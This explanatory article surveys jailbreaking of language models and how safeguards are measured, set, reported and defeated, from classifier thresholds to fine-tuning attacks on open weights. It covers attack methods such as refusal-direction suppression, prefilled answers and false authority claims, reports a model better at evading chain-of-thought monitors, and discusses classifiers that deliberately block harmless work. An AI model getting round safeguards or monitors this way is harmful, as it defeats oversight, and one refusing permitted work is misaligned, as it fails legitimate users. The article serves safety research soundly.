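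Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1, a successor to the version in the leaderboard. This doesn't rule out less serious jailbreaks. Anthropic has also proposed a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. According to SecurityBrief UK, the scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and uses four measures, including how much capability an attacker gains and how broadly the gain applies.

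Both sides of a dispute over Fable 5 could be right, because they had no shared measure of how severe a jailbreak is. A researcher claimed to have jailbroken the model around its launch. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information, as Kovacs reported in *SecurityWeek*. 0DIN, a bounty programme for jailbreaks, said it already had eleven when the researcher's made headlines.

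Commercial rankings disagree too. On F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, GPT-5.4 is the fourth most secure model, with a score of 93.21. But 0DIN ranks it the riskiest on its list, after 492 of 1,385 attacks succeeded. Both organisations work in the security business, and each uses its own tests. A customer who looked at only one ranking could misjudge how the model would perform against other attacks.

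### How useful a jailbroken model remains

Timm and colleagues required answers to be specific and relevant but didn't check whether they were accurate. Souly and colleagues found in 2024 that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable, so counts of successful attacks may overstate the danger.

Researchers call this loss a jailbreak tax. If a model answers a share $A_0$ of questions correctly in normal use and $A_j$ while jailbroken, one can write the tax as

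$$\frac{A_0-A_j}{A_0}.$$

The two attacks cut Claude Opus 4's GPQA score from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%, relative losses of 34% and 56%. These figures may understate the damage, because guessing would score 25%. Subtracting 25 points from every score raises the losses to 51% and 85%.

In 2025, Nikolić, Tramèr and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured the jailbreak tax, the capability a model loses when jailbroken, by jailbreaking a model trained to refuse mathematics. Mathematics suits this purpose because researchers can check the answers without obtaining dangerous material. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%, according to The Cognitive Revolution. But in May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, by Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that the tax had almost disappeared in newer leading models.

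These results needn't contradict each other. The 92% loss was the worst case among the attacks in the earlier study, and the later study tested more capable models. A stronger model can probably decode a disguised request and still answer it well. Greater capability helped attackers in a similar way in 2023, when encoded requests worked on GPT-4 but mostly confused GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The tax may still be substantial on a system with strong classifiers, if getting past them requires disguising both the request and the answer. A defender needs to know how much performance the model loses under the jailbreak that reduces it least and still works on that system. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers publish how their models perform after someone has bypassed the safeguards.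 Until they do, Gleave's advice not to rely on the tax for safety seems right.

A company can also reduce capability deliberately. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity task, the system hands it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. An attacker who is detected gets only the older model's help, even after jailbreaking it.

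### Whether attack or defence has the advantage

FAR.AI argues in its launch post that "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology," because the weaker companies could adopt defences that their competitors have already described publicly and deployed. Timm and colleagues note that the strongest systems have had more than a year of work on layered safeguards, beginning with Anthropic's in May 2025 and OpenAI's in July 2025.

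The comparisons support this explanation of the gap between companies. F5 Labs (2026) found in July that the latest flagship models had fairly similar capability scores, but their security scores ranged from 16 to 93. In August, it ranked the newly added Grok 4.5 last for security. Its leaderboard has since listed another xAI model, Grok 4.7 High, in third place. If F5's tests are a fair guide, a company's protection against known attacks can improve from very weak to competitive between one model and another.

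Gleave spent much of a decade of research on adversarial attacks arguing that attackers had the advantage. He now thinks defenders have it when the harmful task needs detailed help over many turns. An attack on an image classifier only has to cause one wrong label, whereas a jailbroken language model has to understand the harmful request and keep helping for thousands of tokens without any monitor detecting it. He also says that even a jailbroken model tends to reveal in its chain of thought what it is about to do.

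That last advantage may be temporary. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests. Gleave also warns that adding activation probes can make layers more likely to fail together, since several defences may then depend on the same internal signals.

Other researchers expect determined attackers to keep getting through. Davies says that his team has found more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress, and that "we're a long way from cracking it". 0DIN says of Fable 5's safeguards, "The door keeps closing. It just never latches." In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an August 2026 article written with Barton-Cooper, Gleave himself calls current safeguards "not robust" but adds that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it.

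Much of this disagreement is about attackers with different budgets. Investment can raise the cost of a jailbreak from $58 to thousands of dollars, or the time it takes from minutes to hours, without making it impossible. There is strong evidence that investment stops cheap attacks. For skilled and patient attackers, the institute's unbroken record of successful attacks is better evidence than a clean result on 1,500 fixed combinations. A minimum cost of $14,200 would deter many individuals, but not an organised criminal group or a government.

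To show that defence has the advantage, researchers would also need to know what it costs. If a company spends ten million dollars to make an attack ten thousand dollars more expensive, the money may be well spent, but attacking is still cheaper than defending. The comparison should also include the harmless requests that the system turns away, which FAR.AI's test didn't measure. Gleave once asked Fable 5 how sake ferments, and it treated the question as a biology risk and switched to a weaker model. He is more pessimistic about cybersecurity, where wide safety margins would block much ordinary programming.

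If finding a jailbreak takes weeks, the person who finds one also has more reason to keep it secret or sell it. Gleave compares such jailbreaks to zero-days, software flaws that the developer doesn't yet know about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies, and propose borrowing the disclosure practices that software security has used for decades. Without such reports, a company that could fix a weakness quickly may never hear about it.

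## Where to set the threshold and whom to let through

A guard classifier gives each exchange a score, and the company running it sets the threshold at which the system blocks the answer. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also blocks answers to more innocent questions, like Gleave's about sake.

### Why most blocks are mistakes

Harmful requests are so rare that even a good classifier mostly blocks harmless ones. As an illustration with invented traffic, take a service that handles one million exchanges and flags 0.05% of them, about the rate of Anthropic's latest published classifiers. Suppose ten exchanges are truly harmful and the classifier catches nine. It blocks 500 exchanges in all, and 491 of those blocks are false refusals. By Bayes' rule,

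$$\Pr(\text{harmful}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{\Pr(\text{flag}\mid\text{harmful})\,\Pr(\text{harmful})}{\Pr(\text{flag})}=\frac{0.9\times0.00001}{0.0005}=0.018.$$

More than 98% of the blocks are therefore mistakes, even though the classifier blocks only about one legitimate exchange in 2,000.

Whether 491 false refusals are too many depends on what each kind of error costs. Let $C_m$ be the cost of missing a harmful exchange and $C_b$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. If an exchange has probability $p$ of being harmful, blocking it is worthwhile when $p\,C_m>(1-p)\,C_b$, or

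$$p>\frac{C_b}{C_b+C_m}.$$

If a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false refusal, the company should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. The 500 blocks easily meet that standard, with about 55 false refusals for each catch. If the company had to double the flag rate to catch the tenth harmful exchange, it would add 499 false refusals for that one catch. That would still be worthwhile if a miss were a thousand times as bad as a false refusal, but not if it were only a hundred times as bad.

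A company can also make false refusals less harmful by offering a safe completion or an answer from a weaker model, so the user still gets something. If that cuts $C_b$ to a tenth, the same rule justifies blocking at a probability of about 0.01%, so a system with a decent fallback can be much more cautious.

The example treats all ten harmful exchanges as equally bad, but in practice the one that gets through may well come from the most skilled attacker.

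### Tests that count both errors

Outsiders can't see a company's traffic, so public tests of false refusal use harmless prompts that a cautious model might refuse. XSTest, a 450-item test that OpenAI used for o1, has become too easy, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which covers 81 models, marks it as saturated. OR-Bench has about 80,000 prompts and includes both sensitive ones that a model should answer and toxic ones that it should refuse. The version described on Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page detects refusals by searching for stock phrases, a method that misjudged many answers in Souly and colleagues' tests.

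*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) scores both risk and false refusal. Professional red-teamers at Scale AI wrote 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, and paired each with a harmless counterpart. For example, a request to plan a modern version of a famous robbery is paired with a request to recount the original. For each adversarial prompt, experts also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the response contains usable details. Three language models answer these questions by majority vote, and the risk score is the percentage of "yes" answers.

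Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which adds private prompts to the public ones, gives these results for models from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Average risk score (0–100) | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1% |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4, with thinking | 24.8 | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.4 | 13.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 54.9 | 1.4% |
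| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.4 | 0.5% |

In the middle of the table, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave riskier answers than Claude Opus 4 and also refused about seven times as many harmless prompts. These results don't fit the simple trade-off between the two errors that the extremes suggest. Better training can evidently reduce both errors, whereas moving the threshold on a given classifier reduces one only by increasing the other.

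The current models GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have risk scores of 13.4 and 15.6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a similar score but refused a fifth of the harmless prompts, so we can't tell from the risk scores alone whether the newer models are better. The rules for counting blocks also favour systems with filters. If a company's filter stops a harmful prompt before the model answers, Scale AI counts the result as safe, but if it stops a harmless one, Scale AI doesn't count the block as a refusal. The test could therefore miss most of the false refusals in a product that relies heavily on classifiers. Knight and colleagues also left out cyberattacks, partly because they couldn't separate legitimate from harmful uses objectively enough for automatic grading.

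The newest combined measure avoids that difficulty by leaving out hard cases. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on December 1, introduced an index built from five tests, including versions of FORTRESS and OR-Bench and a new test that uses common jailbreak techniques. The index averages the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones, giving refusal more weight. The weighting reflects a judgement about $C_m$ and $C_b$, and a customer with different values for them might rank the models differently. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It is therefore a reasonable minimum check but a poor guide to how a model will treat a virologist or a security tester.

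### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a leading model went offline worldwide because of a disagreement over one jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon got past its safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, after learning of the Amazon report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards.

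The US government's order barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 came back the next day. Press reports in Siddiqui's *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describe the same sequence.

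Anthropic maintained throughout that the jailbreak was minor. It said the vulnerabilities were simple and already known, and that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find them too. It also said eight other models, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't already get. But this account comes from the company whose product was offline, and Anthropic said the government's letter contained no details to compare it with.

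Although the jailbreak had, by Anthropic's account, unlocked only routine defensive work, the company trained a new classifier to block it. The classifier succeeds in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more of programmers' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers deliberately set to block many requests it considered probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin much larger than for any earlier model.

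The margin is meant partly to protect against jailbreaks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a request for an exploit scores 0.9 out of 1 and a disguise lowers its score to 0.5. The disguised request gets past a threshold of 0.6. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 blocks it, but also blocks every honest request that scores between 0.3 and 0.6. A weak jailbreak may then get an attacker only answers to requests in the margin, which are of little use for an attack. Anthropic believes the June technique got no further than the margin.

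In July Anthropic published the four categories into which its classifiers sort cybersecurity requests.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users |
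| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large share as the safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, reverse-engineering malware | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic blocks prohibited activities even when they are part of defenders' normal work, because they offer attackers far more than defenders. For high-risk dual use, it says that legitimate and harmful requests differ in who is doing the work and with what authority, which a classifier can't reliably learn from the text.

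Anthropic argues that defenders generally gain more than attackers from learning about a vulnerability, so it wanted Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that competing models could find, but not those that only top experts could. This rule is difficult for a classifier to apply because nobody knows how hard a vulnerability is to find until someone has found it. The boundary also has to move whenever competing models improve.

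The boundary soon moved. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the version released in September is allowed to search for vulnerabilities but still not to develop exploits. Users of the company's coding agent could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that drop comes from allowing vulnerability searches, so it doesn't mean that the classifiers became 60% more accurate.

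The margin was widest in biology, where Fable 5 launched with almost all questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company judged the model could give a malicious user significant help with a biological weapon. Legitimate and dangerous tasks can be nearly identical. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

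In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. In the company's testing, the number of biology requests handed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. So by Anthropic's later standard, most of the biology requests that the launch classifier had stopped were fine to answer. The company says it expected this, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. That argument is fair for people who wanted Fable 5 for law or software, but biologists got little from the release until August, and even then virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed off limits.

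### Different safeguards for vetted users

Fable and Mythos are one model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for users whom Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists two ways to get access to the current version. Security teams apply through the Cyber Verification Program, and life scientists through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Each program relaxes the safeguards for its own field. For instance, all the other safeguards still applied to a biologist with access to Mythos 5.1.

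Vetting helps because it changes the base rate. In the earlier example, one exchange in 100,000 was harmful. If vetted users are a hundred times less likely to ask for something harmful and the classifier works as before, it makes about 5,500 false refusals for every harmful exchange it catches, instead of 55. If stopping one harmful exchange is worth a thousand false refusals, blocking is no longer worthwhile, and the company should relax the safeguards for this group. The real ratio would probably be even worse, because security staff and virologists routinely ask about dangerous things.

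Vetting can fail because an attacker may pass it, steal a vetted account or work for a vetted organisation. The vetted account is then more useful to the attacker than an ordinary one. Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default to monitor them for misuse, but some customers can't accept this retention for confidentiality reasons. Anthropic is developing a system that monitors data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

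People outside the programmes objected from the start. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that the June launch, which promoted Fable 5 for drug discovery, met a backlash from AI researchers once it emerged that the model would send questions about biological and chemical research and cybersecurity to an older model. The complaint is understandable, because the public version blocked professional work in the field the launch advertised. Security researchers had similar trouble. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that the system switched to Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 was asked for recent literature on jailbreaks for that article, which is about how to score them.

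Access has also depended on nationality and timing, so even a vetting scheme that is right in principle can leave most legitimate researchers waiting. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, and the life sciences programme had just enrolled its first participants. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered research groups credits of up to $50,000 per project, but biologists and chemists could use them only on the Opus models.

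The excluded researchers lose more when the gap between the models is larger. On a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and the cheaper Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, the scores were 89.6% and 81.3%. These gaps are fairly small. If a fallback model comes this close to the one it replaces, both legitimate users and attackers lose less when the system switches, so the protection has to come from the fallback model's own safeguards.

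### How severe is a jailbreak?

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed standard for how bad a jailbreak must be to justify a shutdown. This question will come up again because some jailbreaks will always exist. Vassilev published a proof in June 2026 that, in Resilient Cyber's summary, no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't show how hard the remaining prompts are to find or how much harm they do, and a severity score has to measure both.

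Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, CJS, scores four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain ($g$) | Existing tools do as well | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth ($b$) | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation ($w$) | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
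| Discoverability ($d$) | Takes months of specialist work, or only a trusted reporter knows it | Already public |

The first two axes describe what an attacker gets, and the other two how soon it could cause trouble. The provisional level is

$$L=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } g=0,\\ f(g+b+w+d) & \text{if } g>0,\end{cases}$$

where $f$ converts the total into one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level, for example when there is no quick fix or when the jailbreak has exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

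Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had made a model find the flaw that month, and no other tool could have found it, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If the same jailbreak makes a model find Log4Shell today, the capability gain is zero and the level drops to CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

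By this logic, the June jailbreak would have scored at or near zero, because other models could do everything it unlocked. That score may be right, but it also suited the company drafting the scale.

Measuring a jailbreak against what is already available is also a problem when several companies are equally careless. If three companies each release a model that gives expert hacking help after a simple jailbreak, each can point out that the other two already offer the same help, and all three jailbreaks could score zero. The scale measures only the danger that one more jailbreak adds, and a government deciding whether to act also needs to know how much danger the public is in overall.

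An older score from the bounty programme 0DIN treats shared weaknesses in the opposite way. As 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out,

$$\text{score}=10\,(0.25\,V+0.15\,M+0.30\,R+0.30\,F).$$

$V$ and $M$ are the shares of vendors and models affected, $R$ is the share of subjects on which the technique works, and $F$ is the average quality of the output. A jailbreak that affects three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average quality of 80%, scores 6.95. The score rises with the number of vendors affected, but the formula has no term for capability gain, so a technique that extracts textbook facts from many models could outscore one that extracts new information from a single model.

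Anthropic drafted its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, describes it as a counterpart to CVSS, the software industry's 0-to-10 score for vulnerabilities, and lists capability gain, scope and ease of deployment among its criteria.

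Resilient Cyber thinks a common scale is useful but warns against repeating the mistakes made with CVSS. For years the US government set repair deadlines largely by CVSS score, which doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed. The government has since switched to a method that considers such context. CJS has the same problem, because it would give a jailbreak technique the same score on a customer-service chatbot, where it is a nuisance, as on an agent that can change a company's live systems, where it is an emergency.

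The article also objects to AI companies maintaining the scale by which others judge their products. It favors a neutral host such as OWASP, a security non-profit that is developing a broader score called AIVSS. The companies do have a conflict of interest, but the article's author also has a stake in the choice, as a founding member of AIVSS.

### Where to report a jailbreak

A severity score is useful only if someone reports the jailbreak, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how difficult that can be. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either have no vulnerability programme or exclude jailbreaks from it. SpaceXAI directs people to an email address instead. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to that address, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

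OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars them from disclosing even jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless it consents. It isn't clear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. The companies also grade the submissions themselves, using criteria that researchers can't see, and a company that advertises its resistance to red-teamers has a reason to give low grades.

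Some secrecy is justified because a published jailbreak for weapons can do harm before the company fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that confidentiality agreements should cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but they object to indefinite silence. They want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place or a reasonable period has passed, and to tell governments and other affected companies earlier.

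Anthropic already runs something close to this for cybersecurity. After the suspension, it opened a channel for Fable 5 on the reporting platform HackerOne. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, publish it once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies. The channel doesn't pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between this channel and the weapons programme to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risk. Anthropic might reply that leaking instructions for a weapon is more dangerous than leaking a software flaw someone can patch. That would justify tighter rules for prompts and outputs, but hardly for a general description of a jailbreak Anthropic has fixed.

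Google gives a different reason for having no such programme, saying that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines rather than individual fixes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Sangfor's retraining within a day supports their view, at least for known techniques. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that companies fear liability, since a record of a reported danger could help someone sue the company later.

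One longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse, modelled on the centre that has coordinated software vulnerability reports since 1988. It would grade each jailbreak against a standard rubric, notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once, and allow publication after a limited embargo. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to that centre, though AI companies don't have to take part.

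## When the user holds the model's weights

A company that learns of a jailbreak in its own service can retrain a classifier or close an account. If it has also published the model's weights, it can do nothing about the copies that people have already downloaded. Whoever runs a copy can leave out the guard classifiers, logs and bans, so only the model's training protects against misuse.

The largest open-weight models won't run on a home computer, but people can rent the hardware. Only one person needs the skill to remove a safeguard, because others can download the modified copy. Davies reported in December 2025 that the UK AI Security Institute had seen "much, much less progress" on safeguards against attackers who can change the weights.

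### How further training removes refusal

Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a smaller set of examples. It is the usual way to adapt an open-weight model to legal work or a new language, and it can also undo safety training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that attackers can consistently defeat even the methods designed to prevent this within several hundred steps, each of which updates the model's parameters once on a small batch of examples.

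So little training is enough because the attacker only has to weaken the narrow control that Arditi and colleagues found, not teach the model any chemistry. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, weakened it in Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning, by suppressing the model's refusal direction. On three benchmarks, the attack success rate rose from 5–13% to 85–97%. They counted a request as answered if any of 96 variations of the attack worked, so a single attempt would succeed less often.

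Refusal can also weaken by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models protected by circuit breakers on ordinary encyclopedia text, the protection quickly stopped working. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents should therefore retest the safeguards afterwards.

### Customers who fine-tune a closed model

Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a separate version and runs it on its own servers, so the customer can change how the model behaves without ever holding the weights. FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (2025) found that fine-tuning could make OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and an open-weight DeepSeek model comply with harmful requests.

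The provider is still in a much stronger position than a company that has released its weights. It can screen the uploaded examples, test the new version before the customer gets access, and offer fine-tuning only to customers it has vetted. Screening alone isn't enough, because fine-tuning on harmless text can also weaken safeguards. The provider can also keep running its guard classifiers, which are probably the most dependable protection because the customer's fine-tuning doesn't change them. A linear probe may need retraining, because fine-tuning can change the activations it uses as input.

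### DeepSeek-V4-Pro: weak safeguards or open weights?

In May 2026 FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model blocked every direct harmful request. FAR.AI then tried three kinds of attack.

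| Attack | Success across domains | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| A published jailbreak for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, used unchanged | 100% | About 15 minutes |
| A false claim of special authority | 99.6% | About 45 minutes |
| An answer whose opening the attacker has written | 99.6% | About 150 minutes |

The attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so there was almost no jailbreak tax. Struppek and colleagues describe the attackers as low-skill. That description fits the published jailbreak, which anyone could copy, but experienced red-teamers developed the other two, and a beginner might well need longer to do the same.

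Struppek and colleagues ran every attack through DeepSeek's official API without using the weights, so their results show that DeepSeek's safeguards were poor, but not that open weights were the cause. DeepSeek could have trained the new model to resist a jailbreak that was already circulating on social media, or blocked that jailbreak on its own servers. Developers of closed models can be just as careless, as FAR.AI's cheap jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 showed.

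DeepSeek released the model openly, so although it can still fix its API, the published jailbreak will keep working on every copy of the original weights. Better refusal training before release would have helped against people who copy jailbreaks from social media, but much less against someone able to remove refusal altogether.

### Training against later tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make refusal, or a lack of dangerous knowledge, survive fine-tuning. The best-known method is TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They assume an attacker who has the weights but only enough computing power for perhaps 500 steps of fine-tuning. An attacker with a large fraction of the computing power used for the original pre-training could instead train a model without safeguards.

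TAR starts from a model that already has a safeguard. A program repeatedly fine-tunes a copy as an attacker would, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that such an attack would achieve less. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

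Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $a(\theta)$ for the parameters after a simulated attack $a$, drawn from a training set of attacks $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is high when the attacked copy is harmful. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ penalises poor predictions on harmless text and changes to the model's activations on that text. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between these losses. Calculating exactly how a change to the original would affect the attacked copy takes a lot of compute, so TAR computes the correction for the copy and applies it directly to the original.

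Suppose one version of a model refuses 99% of harmful requests now but only 5% after a simulated attack, while another refuses 97% now and 80% after the attack. Ordinary safety training would favour the first version, but tamper-resistant training would favour the second because it still refuses most harmful requests after the attack.

The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to make the attacker's loss as high as possible, it learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker soon recovered. For dangerous knowledge, they got better results by training the attacked copy to spread its probability evenly over possible next tokens, which eventually blocked the simulated attacker at every step. In tests with up to 26 attacks, they reported resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

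O'Brien and colleagues later decided not to use TAR as a comparison because it takes a lot of compute and is delicate. They cite two studies which found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made models less fluent and harmed unrelated abilities.

An attacker with the weights may not need fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B with TAR or SEAM, then suppressed the refusal direction in each. SEAM is a defence designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. The table gives attack success rates before and after the suppression.

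| Benchmark | TAR | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 5% → 26% | 2% → 73% |
| AdvBench | 4% → 62% | 0% → 96% |
| HarmBench | 29% → 33% | 1% → 93% |

TAR resisted this attack better than SEAM did, but how much better is unclear. Elsewhere in the paper, Kuo and colleagues put TAR's figures after the attack at 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench. Tamirisa and colleagues designed TAR only against fine-tuning, so these results don't contradict their claim, but they show that the claim covers only part of what an attacker can do. Kuo and colleagues' own remedy was to add this attack to the training, which lowered success rates by only 10% to 20%.

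### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge instead of teaching it to withhold that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data without documents about dual-use biology.

Their full filter has two stages. A program first searches for blocklisted terms, such as "pathogen", and keeps any document with fewer than two, which is about 92% of the pre-training data. A small classifier then selects which of the remaining documents to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more blocklisted terms.

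The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice biology questions that can serve as a proxy for weapons knowledge. The original test was easy to game: always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran another version in which the model couldn't compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not appear to lower their scores on subjects unrelated to biology.

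The filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models whose defences were added after pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on biology papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, and they still had little of the proxy knowledge. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia text restored none of it. It makes sense that missing knowledge is harder to restore than a suppressed ability, because the attacker has to teach the model the subject.

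That is a strong result, though the attack used fairly little compute. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. A criminal group with the right papers to train on could continue much longer, and the experiment doesn't show how much the model would then learn.

Filtering also doesn't protect against information that the user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models could use it. An agent with a search tool could find such passages by itself. The researchers argue that people who can search for the information gain less from the model, although beginners may still need help understanding and combining what they find. Adding circuit breakers stopped the filtered models from using the passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined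 fine-tuning with passages in the prompt.

The test also used small models and multiple-choice questions, which don't measure whether someone could carry out a laboratory procedure. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. Filtering also removes the knowledge for vaccine researchers as well as attackers. For a closed model, O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a database of the missing material, but a developer can't control who adds such a database to an open-weight model.

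### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers of open-weight models have to act before they release the weights. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot, another Chinese company, went further in October by removing cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

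Moonshot noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the skill to security material in its mid-training data, which a model sees between pre-training and post-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both but kept the general coding tasks.

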